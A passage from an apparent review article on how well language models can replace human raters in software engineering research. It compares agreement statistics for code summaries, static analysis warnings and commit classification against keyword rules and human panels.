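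On static analysis warnings, people agreed with each other at 0.80, but the models agreed with them at only 0.15. Christoph Treude, a co-author of the paper, discussed this result with Jones in *Reducing human effort in rating software*, an article from his university. He calls the task "high-context" because a rater has to examine the code change, the project's history and the meaning of the warning. He argues that models do better on "low-context" tasks with clear categories.

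That distinction fits the results for warnings but not for causality. Each causality item is a single sentence with a yes-or-no answer, yet the models reached only half the human level of agreement. The human figure of 0.44 may be too low, because it includes one pair of raters with an α of −0.05. The other six pairs average 0.53.

### Differences between the six models

For five of the tasks, averaging each model's published α with the individual human raters gives these figures:

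| Task | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java methods: goals | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Name-value consistency | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Summary: similarity | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Causality | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
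| Static analysis warnings | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

Claude did best on four of the five tasks, but the order of the other models changes from task to task. GPT-3.5 slightly outperformed GPT-4 on similarity and was far behind it on variable names. Llama 3 matched the human figure on variable names and did better than any closed model on the warnings, although its score of 0.39 there is less than half of what people achieved. It scored no better than chance on similarity.

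When rating summaries, Llama 3 chose only "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" and never the two middle options, which helps explain the low score. When the options are treated as unordered categories, a model's "strongly agree" and a person's "agree" count as a disagreement, even though both ratings are favorable. Merging the four options into "agree" and "disagree" would show how much of the disagreement was only about strength.

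Researchers can spot such habits without human labels by counting how often a model uses each option. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model used only three levels of a five-level scale across fifty judgements, while one human annotator used four and the other used all five. After a person replaced the model as second annotator, κ rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

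Ahmed and colleagues left GPT-3.5 and the open-weight models out of their averages because those models favoured particular answers. But averaging the other three also hides large differences between them. The average of 0.44 for similarity includes 0.56 for Claude and 0.37 for GPT-4, and Gemini was no better than the random control on the warnings. Someone planning a study will normally pick one model, and its result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

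A language model may also be the wrong tool for some of these tasks. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) used the same human similarity ratings to evaluate an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are. The model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average human rating and cost $0.000002 per query. Claude reached at most 0.61 at $0.024 per query, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompt asked Claude to rate a summary's overall quality, not its similarity to another summary.

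### Agreement between models as a screen

Comparing models with each other requires no human ratings beyond the few examples in the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues therefore tested whether agreement between models could show in advance which tasks are suitable. Across the ten tasks, agreement between models had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with agreement between models and people. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. The researchers propose having several strong models label every item and calculating the mean α between the models. If it exceeds 0.5, they suggest that a model can replace one human rating per item, and otherwise only on selected items.

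When two models label an item differently, at least one of them must differ from any given human label, so models that often disagree with each other cannot all match people well. High agreement between models does not show that they match people, because they can make the same mistake, as later work on commits confirms.

The statistical evidence for the screen is weak. With ten tasks, a correlation of 0.65 is only just significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. The tasks are also not independent, since seven of them come from two data sets. Averaging within each data set raises the correlation to 0.9, but with five points, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Much of the original correlation depends on two tasks, causality and the warnings, and it drops to 0.42 without them.

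There is even less evidence for the threshold of 0.5. Ahmed and colleagues chose it after seeing the same ten results and caution that it may not always work. No task falls between 0.39 and 0.66, so any cut-off in that range would have sorted the tasks identically. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) calls 0.5 too low and gives α > 0.8, combined with a human check on a sample, as an example of a suitable standard. Of the ten tasks, only the goals of Java methods would pass at 0.8. That standard would exclude the operations and effects of the same methods, although the models did nearly as well as people on them.

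The outcome also depends on which models are compared. On causality, agreement was 0.68 between Claude and GPT-4 but only about 0.25 between Gemini and each of them, which lowered the average to 0.39. A researcher who had used only Claude and GPT-4 would have approved the task for model labeling, even though GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.27, compared with 0.44 between people.

The models failed most clearly on conciseness, where they agreed with one another at 0.74 and with people at 0.21. Ahmed and colleagues point out that people hardly agreed with one another here, partly because one rater was much harder to satisfy than the rest. That explains the low human figures, but not why the models were as consistent on conciseness as on accuracy and adequacy.

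The models in the benchmark may have been rating something other than conciseness. Robinson and Kummerfeld asked a model to rate a different set of summaries for accuracy, adequacy and conciseness in turn, and its scores barely changed. Its conciseness scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of adequacy and only 0.35 with human ratings of conciseness. It sometimes explained a low conciseness score by saying that the summary contained incorrect information. If the models in the benchmark also rated general quality whatever the question, they would agree with each other without measuring conciseness.

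Agreement between models is therefore more useful for rejecting a task than for approving one. Later studies use it cautiously. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites low agreement between models as a warning sign and treats model labels as provisional until people have checked them. Naik and colleagues, whose judges all came from one model family, treat their agreement as evidence of consistency that cannot replace a comparison with human raters. Ahmed and colleagues mention a more direct but more expensive alternative, in which people label part of the data and researchers compare human-model agreement with human-human agreement on that part.

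### Selecting items by the model's confidence

A model may be reliable on some items and not on others. To find the reliable ones, Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4's *output probability*, the probability that the model assigned to the label it gave. They sorted the items by this probability and started with the top 10%. For each of these items, they replaced one randomly chosen human rating with GPT-4's label, then recalculated α for the whole data set. They repeated this 100 times, then did the same with larger shares of the items. They considered a replacement acceptable if α was statistically indistinguishable from its value with human raters alone.

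| Task | Ratings per item | Items on which GPT-4 could replace one rating | Rating effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: accuracy, adequacy, conciseness | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| Java methods: goals, operations, effects | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| Name-value consistency | 11 | 100% | 9% |
| Summary: similarity | 3 | 50% | 16.5% |
| Causality | 2 | 60% | 30% |
| Static analysis warnings | 2 | 50% | 25% |

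The share of rating work saved is the share of items on which a model replaces one rater, divided by the number of ratings each item needs. Replacing one rating on every item saves a third of the work if each item needs three ratings, and 9% if it needs eleven. Selecting items by the model's probability generally worked better than selecting them at random. GPT-4 agreed poorly with people overall on the warnings, but it could still replace one rater on half of them.

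Similarity scores 0.68, above the proposed procedure's threshold of 0.5, so a researcher would replace one human rating on every item, but the experiment supports doing so on only half of them. The choice of model may explain this mismatch. Ahmed and colleagues used GPT-4 for this experiment because it let them observe the output probability and they considered it the best model overall. But Claude agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all five tasks in the six-model table, with its largest lead on similarity.

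Some of the savings are easier to achieve than they look. Full replacement is possible for conciseness because people agree so little that a model can hardly lower agreement further. For variable names, each item has eleven ratings, so replacing one affects only 10 of the 55 pairs of raters. Replacing one person with the random control would lower the average agreement from 0.52 to about 0.41, and with 40 items, the confidence interval is wide. Failing to find a difference under these conditions is weak evidence that the model is as good as a person. Researchers have since developed formal tests for that question.

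Choosing where to stop is also hard in a new study. Ahmed and colleagues found the 50% and 60% limits by using human ratings for all the items, which is the work a researcher hopes to avoid. They suggest stopping where the model's probability begins to fall. On causality and the warnings, the probability stayed around 0.80 for the first 50% to 60% of items and then declined, which roughly matches the limits. GPT-4 assigned high probabilities to most of its answers, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.8 may not work for every task.

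### Replacing one rater but not the panel

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace all the human raters on selected items. They required its label to match the majority of the human ratings, or both ratings if there were only two. GPT-4 matched more often when it was more confident, but it still made some errors on the 10% of items where it was most confident. They found a range of probabilities in which GPT-4 consistently matched the majority only for the Java methods. They conclude that replacing all the raters is risky even on selected items.

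Using several models as raters creates another problem, because they agree with each other more than people do. Averaging the pairwise values from the benchmark shows what happens to a panel of three as models take people's places:

| Panel | Accuracy of summaries | Conciseness of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Two people, one model | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| One person, two models | 0.57 | 0.39 |
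| Three models | 0.76 | 0.74 |

With three models, agreement on conciseness triples, even though each model agrees with people no better than before. A reader who saw only the 0.74 would think the labels were far more reliable than the human ones. Treude also warned Jones that models may err in one direction, for example by always giving higher quality scores, and that agreement between models would not reveal this. He said readers had sometimes "over-interpreted" the paper as support for replacing human raters entirely.

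### Results with newer models

All six models are now obsolete, and nobody appears to have rerun the ten tasks with their successors. The original results may also depend on the prompts. Treude told Jones that the team had not varied them systematically. Newer studies of related tasks have had mixed results. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not consistently outperform older models at rating code summaries, commit messages and code readability.

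The closest evidence on static analysis warnings comes from Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*. They labelled four data sets by hand and asked three newer models whether each warning was a false alarm, which differs from asking whether a later change resolved it. The best models' F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the data set. Newer models can therefore do well on some collections of warnings, but their labels still need to be validated on each new collection.

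Evidence from outside software is more favourable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same codebooks for 14 political science classification tasks, with 100 texts per task. The students did not discuss difficult cases. Except for one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students.

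Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. Unlike selection by output probability, this works with models that do not disclose their probabilities. But it assumes that the models can do the task, so that they disagree mainly because a text or a rule is ambiguous. This assumption did not hold for the static analysis warnings in 2024, since the two human raters agreed at 0.80 and the models at only 0.12 on the same items.

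## Sorting commits by purpose: models, keyword rules and people compared

None of the ten tasks in the 2024 benchmark involved labeling commits by purpose, although researchers often need that label. Other studies cover this task and also test keyword rules, which the benchmark did not include and which researchers had used to sort commits for more than twenty years. A model that labels commits less well than a careful person may still be a large improvement on those rules.

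### From GPT-3.5 to newer models on the same data set

*Commit Classification into Maintenance Activities Using In-Context Learning* (Sazid, Kuri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could sort commits given only definitions of the categories. The study used 1,151 commits from 11 Java projects, which Levin and Yehudai had labelled as corrective, perfective or adaptive for a 2017 paper. The researchers sent each commit message, without its diff, to GPT-3.5 (the paper calls it GPT-3) through a Google Sheets add-on. The model matched the human label on 75.7% of the commits, with a κ of 0.62. Three classifiers that earlier researchers had trained on the same data had κ values of 0.59, 0.62 and 0.78, so a prompt with three definitions did about as well as two of the three trained classifiers.

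Adding examples to the prompt made the results worse:

| Examples per category | Accuracy | κ | Corrective commits found | Perfective commits found | Adaptive commits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 0.62 | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| One | 70.0% | 0.53 | 73% | 87% | 36% |
| Two | 65.6% | 0.46 | 62% | 94% | 25% |

The model overused the perfective label, especially when it was given examples. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled 46% of the commits perfective with no examples and about 65% with two per category, compared with 35% in the human labels. Sazid and colleagues suggest that commit messages vary so much between projects that a handful of examples biases the model. The particular examples, which they picked at random, may also have contributed. Both perfective examples concern tests. One message reads "Fixed typos in test", and the other adds debugging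 output around a test that sometimes fails. These could easily lead a model to label fixes as perfective. The study tried only one set of examples, so it is unclear whether others would have had the same effect.

Härtel (2026), in *Agentic Repository Mining*, gave three later models a sample from the same data set. When the models saw only the commit message and could reason before answering, Mistral Large 3 matched 89.9% of the human labels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.5% and Llama 3.3 70B 93.8%. Without reasoning, Claude matched 87.6%. If the models assigned the three categories in about the same proportions as in the human labels, the results with reasoning correspond to a κ between 0.83 and 0.90. The sample had only 129 commits, because Härtel left out very large repositories, and is too small to rank the three models reliably. However, the improvement over GPT-3.5 is too large to be explained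 by the sample.

The data set had been public for years, so the models might have learned the labels in training. To check, Härtel gave Claude a commit's identifier without its message. Claude was right 45.2% of the time, less than the 50.4% it would have scored by always answering "corrective". It therefore probably hadn't memorised which label went with which identifier. The result is weaker evidence that it hadn't memorised the messages, because it might have learned those without their identifiers.

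Härtel also examined the 15 commits on which at least two of his setups disagreed with the human label. He judged the human label wrong in six cases and the definitions ambiguous in seven, such as when a commit contained only tests. He found one clear error by the models and could not settle the last case. He made these judgements alone, and because he examined only disagreements, he could not find commits that the models and the original labeller both got wrong. Still, at around 90% accuracy, the remaining disagreements on this data set come as much from the labels and definitions as from the models.

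### Ten types instead of three

Zeng and colleagues had models sort commits into the ten types of Conventional Commits, a harder task. Developers often choose the wrong prefix, so the researchers wrote clearer definitions and had two people label 2,000 commits, 200 of each type. The two disagreed on only 79, with a reported κ of 0.9. This agreement is unusually high, partly because the annotators excluded every commit that mixed several types. The researchers then removed the prefixes from the messages so that a model could not copy the developer's answer.

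They used most of the labelled commits to *fine-tune* CodeLlama and Llama 2, two open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of the task. GPT-4 received only the definitions, the message and the diff. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was a further baseline. All four models labelled the same 400 test commits. Each type made up exactly a tenth of these, so chance agreement is 0.1 however a model distributes its labels, and κ depends only on accuracy.

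| Model | How it learned the task | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | Fine-tuned | 76.5% | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | Fine-tuned | 75.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | Definitions in the prompt | 69.5% | 0.66 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 54.3% | 0.49 |

The small fine-tuned models beat a far larger model that was given only the definitions. CodeLlama beat GPT-4 by 28 commits out of 400, which is probably more than luck, and Llama 2 by five. Fine-tuning lets a model learn how an annotation team labels borderline cases, which a short list of definitions does not convey. But it takes well over a thousand labelled commits, which researchers have to label again if they change the codebook.

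CodeLlama would probably do worse on an ordinary project. It scored lowest on "chore", the type for commits that fit nowhere else (F1 0.54), and on "refactor" (0.61). Zeng and colleagues drew their sample from 88,704 commits, in which "chore" is the second most common prefix and "refactor" the fourth. A test set with equal numbers of every type gives these two less weight than they have in practice. Real projects also contain the mixed commits that the annotators excluded.

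Newer work on Conventional Commits has mostly avoided hand labelling, but this leaves it with a weaker reference. In *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026) gave the diffs of 3,200 commits from the database InfluxDB to three open-weight models and scored the answers against the developers' own prefixes. Prompts with examples worked best, the opposite of the result with GPT-3.5, and asking for step-by-step reasoning brought no further gain. One difference is that Al Hasan and colleagues chose clear and typical examples instead of random ones. The scores measure how well a model predicts what InfluxDB's developers would write, including mistakes such as a misused "feat".

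### Rules, models and people on the same commits

Rahman and colleagues applied keyword rules, language models and human labelling to the same commits in autumn 2026. They were studying later changes to code written by agents, and whether the reasons for those changes differ from the reasons for changing human-written code. Each of their 5,303 commits is the first to modify at least one line that an earlier pull request had added. They sorted these commits into the four maintenance categories, counting new features as adaptive.

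The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, three open-weight models from different developers. The researchers gave all three the same prompt, with definitions of the categories and an instruction to choose the commit's single dominant purpose. The choice had to take into account the size of each change, so a small bug fix inside a big new feature should not decide the label. The input included the full commit message, the list of changed files and the diff. For diffs longer than 200,000 characters, it included only the first and last 100,000. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 and let the models reason before answering.

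The first author labelled commits from a written guide with the same definitions as the prompt, and without access to any classifier's output. The labelling took three rounds because the data set changed during the work. The first two samples came from an earlier version that covered fewer repositories and tracked lines by their number in the file, which is error-prone. When the researchers switched to a better tracking method, they found that 164 of the labelled commits did not modify any line in the study. Another seven changed only third-party code. A third sample covered the repositories that the first two had missed. Of the 789 labels, 618 were usable, and they were spread across repositories in about the same proportions as the full data. A second person also labelled 100 commits.

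| Labels from | κ with the 618 human labels, using message, file list and diff | κ using the message only |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | – | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote of the three models | 0.71 | – |
| Vote weighted by each model's agreement with people | 0.71 | – |
| Dawid-Skene aggregation | 0.72 | – |

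The models agreed with the first author far better than the rules did, and their scores are well above the rules' 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.42. The rules label too many commits corrective because the program checks for signs of a bug fix before anything else. In 584 cases, the rules chose "corrective" while all three models agreed on "adaptive" or all three agreed on "perfective". The reverse happened only 57 times.

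The two people agreed with each other at κ = 0.68 on the 100 commits they both labelled, so this figure is not directly comparable with the models' figures, which come from 618 commits. On those 100 commits, the models' κ ranged from 0.70 to 0.75 with the second rater and from 0.63 to 0.65 with the first author, while the rules' κ was only 0.34 and 0.38. Each model thus agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, slightly better with the second rater and slightly worse with the first author.

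The study compares the two people on only 100 commits, so its estimates are imprecise. They gave the same label to 76 of the commits, and the 95% interval for their κ runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.79. A model could be noticeably better or worse than a second person without the difference showing up. On the 76 commits where the two people agreed, the models gave the same label 84% to 87% of the time and the rules 57%. The models therefore differed from both people on about one in seven of the commits with the most trustworthy labels.

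Labels like these leave little room to measure further progress. If two people following the same guide agree on three out of four commits, a model that agreed with the first author much more often than that would partly be reproducing one person's habits and mistakes. To show that a newer model is better, researchers would need better human labels, for example from several people per commit.

### What the diff adds

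The models did about as well without the diff. DeepSeek's κ rose from 0.70 to 0.74, though this change is too small to mean much. Given only the messages, the models still beat the keyword rules, which search for particular words. Their advantage therefore comes from reading the message as a sentence, not from seeing the code. Leaving out the diffs could reduce the input considerably, since diffs are usually far longer than messages. The full run used about 216 million input tokens (words or parts of words), or some 13,600 per commit and model.

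Including the diff changed some individual labels even though κ stayed the same. Each model gave the same label with and without the diff in only 85% to 88% of cases, and the changes for better and worse roughly cancelled out. This may be harmless in a study that counts categories, but a study that picks out particular commits, such as every bug fix in a release, would get a different list depending on whether the model saw the diff.

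Härtel found much the same when he let Claude and Mistral run as agents that could search the whole repository for evidence. They matched 89% to 90% of the human labels, no better than the same models given only the commit message. In one disagreement, the message included "fix a list.size == 0" and the human label was corrective. The commit only replaced that check with a tidier equivalent and changed some logging, so it repaired nothing. An agent could see this by reading the code, but its answer counted as an error because it differed from the human label. Where people labelled mainly from messages, agreement with their labels can't measure how much a model gains from reading the code.

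Messages are also a poor guide where developers use a term differently from the researcher's codebook. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* first used GPT-5-mini to classify commits by the intent developers stated in their messages. For the types whose meaning had shifted in plugin projects, the researchers then wrote new definitions and had the same model relabel the commits from the diff. An easy way to check whether messages are a good enough guide is to label the validation sample from the full commit and run the model on it with and without the diff, as Rahman and colleagues did.

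### When all three models agree

The three models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human labels. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.84.

| | Commits | Majority label matches the human label |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 521 (84.3%) | 86.0% |
| Two agree, one differs | 94 (15.2%) | 54.3% |
| All three differ | 3 (0.5%) | – |

When one model disagreed with the others, its label matched the human label in 36.2% of cases, so the majority label was more likely to match, but not by much. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people should label the commits on which models disagree. In their sample, checking those 97 commits would raise the share of labels that match the first author's from 81% to 88%. Across all 5,303 commits, checking the disputed ones would take a person about 28 hours at two minutes each.

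The remaining mismatches are harder to find because the models' answers don't show which labels are wrong. On 73 commits, about 60% of those on which a majority vote failed to match the human label, all three models agreed on a label that the first author had not chosen. Agreement between models is still a more reliable guide here than it was in the benchmark of ten tasks, since an 86% match is good for a task on which people agree 76% of the time. But a researcher still needs to check a random sample of the unanimous labels.

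Shared errors also explain why combining the models gained so little, since a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that all three make. For the weighted vote, the researchers estimated each model's weight on nine tenths of the labelled commits and applied it to the remaining tenth, so no commit helped to set the weights used on it. Dawid-Skene aggregation, which infers each model's error rates from the labels alone, reached 0.72, against 0.71 for MiniMax on its own. These figures are too uncertain to justify preferring one combination to another, or any of them to the best single model.

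### Results that depend on the classifier

The choice between rules and models changed the study's findings. Rahman and colleagues divided the code into three groups: code from Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks; code from a "human-supervised" group of GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex; and code from pull requests by human developers. The table shows why later commits changed the code in each group, according to three sets of labels. The human shares are weighted so that the sample reflects the full data.

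| Labels | Whose code the commit changed | Corrective | Perfective | Adaptive | Preventive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Devin | 30.6% | 15.6% | 36.0% | 13.5% |
| | Supervised agents | 36.2% | 12.8% | 30.6% | 10.3% |
| | Human developers | 34.2% | 13.7% | 28.7% | 11.2% |
| Majority vote of models | Devin | 23.3% | 23.7% | 48.8% | 4.2% |
| | Supervised agents | 23.1% | 21.7% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
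| | Human developers | 22.5% | 23.0% | 50.1% | 4.4% |
| Person (618 commits) | Devin | 19.3% | 22.3% | 46.3% | 12.1% |
| | Supervised agents | 28.1% | 19.3% | 42.0% | 10.6% |
| | Human developers | 21.1% | 30.0% | 41.8% | 7.1% |

With the keyword labels, developers appear to change Devin's code less often to fix bugs, and more often to add features, than they change human-written code. The difference is small but statistically significant (p < 0.001). It is not significant with labels from any of the models or their combinations (p ≥ 0.37), or with the human labels (p = 0.37).

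The rules' labels may reflect a difference in how people write commit messages. The rules could not classify 12.2% of the commits that changed human code, compared with 4.3% of those that changed Devin's code, because the messages contained none of the expected words. An earlier version had a clearer case of the same problem: it treated "auth" as a sign of security work, so it matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. With this error, agent code appeared to need preventive changes in 29.7% of cases, against 18.8% for human code. The researchers fixed this by matching whole words only. Keyword rules are especially risky when comparing groups that write differently, because they then make more errors for one group than the other.

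Rahman and colleagues also compared agents' changes with people's, and the rules and the models produced opposite results. The rules classified 46.9% of agents' changes as corrective, compared with 33.4% of people's. Every model classified agents' changes as corrective less often than people's, and as preventive more often. The 60 agent-made changes in the human sample also leaned towards preventive work.

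The models have their own bias, which the overall κ does not show. They labeled about half of all commits adaptive, compared with 42% to 46% in the human labels, and only 4% to 5% preventive, compared with 7% to 12%. A researcher studying preventive maintenance would therefore count roughly half as many preventive commits using the models' labels as using the person's. Because the bias affects all three groups similarly, it distorts comparisons between groups less than it distorts the counts. The researchers treat their results as evidence about relative differences and do not claim exact shares.

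### A difference that appears only in the labelled sample

The human labels suggest that developers' changes to code from supervised agents are more often defect fixes than their changes to human code (28.1% against 21.1%), and less often improvements. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.038), but not after correcting for two comparisons (p = 0.076). None of the model-based approaches shows such a difference on the full 5,303 commits.

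To test whether the models had missed something that a person could see, Rahman and colleagues ran the comparison separately on the commits with human labels and on the rest. On the labelled commits, the models' labels gave nearly the same difference as the person's, and their majority vote put the corrective share 6.6 percentage points higher for supervised agents than for people. On the 4,155 unlabelled commits from the two groups, the gap was −0.3 points. The models could evidently detect the difference, but it existed only in the labelled sample.

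An unlucky sample is therefore the most likely explanation. The labelled and unlabelled commits did not differ in repository, date or message length, and reweighting the sample did not remove the gap. Splitting a few hundred commits into three groups and four categories leaves only a few dozen in some cells, so differences of several points will sometimes occur by chance. Researchers usually judge models against human labels, but here model labels on thousands of commits exposed a weakness in a conclusion drawn from hundreds of human labels. This check works only because the same models had first reproduced the human result on the sample.

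Rahman and colleagues then corrected the models' shares for labelling errors. They used the 618 commits to build a confusion matrix, which shows how often a model gives each label to commits from each human category. From this matrix, they estimated the shares the model would have reported without those errors. The table gives the share of corrective commits for the majority vote, with 95% intervals.

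| Whose code the commit changed | Before correction | Corrected, same error rates for all groups | Corrected, separate error rates for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents | 23.1% | 24.0% (19.8–27.6) | 24.8% (20.0–29.6) |
| Devin | 23.3% | 24.4% (19.5–29.3) | 26.1% (16.5–38.3) |
| Human developers | 22.5% | 23.6% (20.6–26.7) | 23.1% (17.9–27.4) |

About one change in four fixes a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The correction barely moves the shares, because the majority vote wrongly labels about as many commits corrective as it misses. The last column matters for comparing groups, since a single set of error rates is valid only if the model's error rates are the same in every group. The majority vote matched the human label on 83.0% of commits for supervised agents, 77.7% for Devin and 80.2% for human code, differences that are not significant. But estimating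 Devin's error rates separately leaves so few labelled commits that the interval spans 22 percentage points. There is no sign in these data that developers repair Devin's code more often than human code, but a considerable difference can't be ruled out.

### How far the comparison reaches

The first author supplied all 618 labels, and agreement was measured with only one colleague, on 100 commits. Another pair of annotators might have agreed more or less than 0.68, which would make the same models look worse or better. The first author's labels were independent of the models' answers, and the written guide and notes are public, so other researchers can relabel the commits.

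The study also tested only one set of keyword rules, and better ones may exist. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) studied the same question about agents' code in 182 repositories, using a classifier that relies mainly on rules. The classifier first scores a commit by the types of file it changes, so a commit that changes only test files gets points as a test. It then adds points for Conventional Commits prefixes and for keywords in the first line of the message, and picks the purpose with the most points. If purposes tie or none scores enough, a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, classifies the commit from its message and file names. One author labelled 100 random commits, and the classifier agreed with those labels at κ = 0.94.

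That is far above the 0.38 of Rahman's rules, and also above the 0.68 that Rahman's two people reached with each other. The gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100. It is probably due in part to the different categories. Xia and Miller distinguish purposes such as dependency updates, documentation, merges and releases, many of which are recognisable from a file name or a standard phrase. It is harder to tell whether a commit mainly improves a function or extends it. The language model also handles the most ambiguous commits, so the figure does not measure the rules alone. And one member of the team that designed the classifier did all the labelling, so there is no measure of agreement between people to show how hard the task was.

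The study's main result could still depend on the choice of classifier, despite a high κ on a small sample. Xia and Miller report that agents' code receives corrective changes at nearly one and a half times the rate of human code. Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data and found that the rate for agents' code was 0.68 times the human rate with labels from their keyword rules and 1.37 times with labels from models. Neither figure differs significantly from 1, so this does not refute the original result, but the direction of the effect depended on the labelling method. Rahman and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis with a second classifier even when the first has performed well in validation.

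Sorting commits into four broad categories is a fairly easy test. Härtel also gave his models 212 of the changed lines that Herbold and colleagues' annotators had labelled, and asked whether each line belonged to the bug fix or was a test, documentation or something else. The models matched the human label on only 46% to 58% of the lines. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 37%. The original annotators had not reached a consensus on 42 lines, and for these Härtel counted "unclear" as the right answer. Across all his tasks, the models rarely chose it. Llama did so for 17 of the 84 unclear items it labelled, and no other setup did so for more than two.

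## Comparing a model with one person or with a panel

The study that tried keyword rules, models and human labelling on the same commits compared each model with one person at a time, and compared the two people with each other in the same way. Many other studies mix two kinds of comparison. They combine several people's labels into one, by vote, discussion or averaging, and score the model against this *pooled label*, but they estimate what a person would achieve from how well pairs of people agreed. The pooled label is an easier target than another person's labels, so the model looks better than it is.

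### Why a pooled label is easier to match

A rating depends partly on what most raters would think of the item and partly on the rater's own slips, habits and strictness. When researchers average several ratings, the individual quirks partly cancel out. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, analysed a data set in which three experts had scored the coherence of 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5. The scores of two experts had a correlation of about 0.56. A fourth expert of the same quality would also reach about 0.56 with each of the three, but about 0.67 with their average. For raters who are equally accurate and make independent errors, the formula is

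r(panel) = r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

where r is the correlation between two people and k is the number of people in the panel.

Noise in human ratings limits how closely even a perfect model can correlate with them. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) proposes an estimate of this limit. The square of the estimate corresponds to the correlation expected between the original ratings and a second round of ratings of the same items. A model that perfectly predicted the three experts' shared judgement would have a correlation of 0.89 with their average but only 0.75 with any one of them.

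*CommitSuite* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 63,533 commits in the Conventional Commits format, shows the mismatch most plainly. Wan and colleagues wanted a model to assess commit messages on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a message gives a reason for the change. Three developers judged 300 generated messages separately, then settled their disagreements in a moderated session. The developers' pairwise κ averaged 0.817 before that session, while DeepSeek-V3's κ with the final labels was 0.849. Wan and colleagues concluded that the model was slightly more reliable than a person.

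A rough calculation suggests that DeepSeek-V3 was less reliable than a single developer. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally common, that the three developers make independent errors at the same rate, and that the final label is their majority vote. A pairwise κ of 0.817 then means that each developer is wrong on 4.8% of judgements and the majority on 0.7%. A fourth developer of the same quality would reach a κ of about 0.89 with the final labels, compared with the model's 0.849. The model would reach about 0.78 with individual developers. These figures are approximate because the real labels came from discussion and real errors overlap, but the model's 0.849 against the developers' 0.817 is no evidence that the model was more reliable than they were.

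The single κ also hides differences between the criteria. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply a κ of almost 0.9 on three criteria and about 0.66 on the other two, which are whether a message avoids redundancy and whether it describes only changes that are in the code.

### Three measures of the gap

He and colleagues studied how often a fairer baseline changes the conclusion. They re-analysed three data sets that include each person's ratings, along with the ratings of a leading model from each original study.

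| What people rated | Items | Ratings per item | Scale | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries: content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages: "What" and "Why" | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of Java methods | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

They measured agreement with the version of Krippendorff's α for ordered scales and used the median of the human ratings as the pooled label. From these they calculated three gaps, each of which is positive when people do better than the model:

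- The *raw gap* is people's agreement with one another minus the model's agreement with the panel's median. This is the usual, mismatched comparison.
- The *matched gap* gives people a pooled target too. Researchers hold out each person in turn, score that person against the median of the others, and subtract the model's agreement with the panel's median.
- The *pairwise gap* uses no pooled label. It is the average agreement between two people minus the average agreement between the model and one person.

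Suppose that four people and a model rate five commit messages:

| Message | A | B | C | D | Median | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

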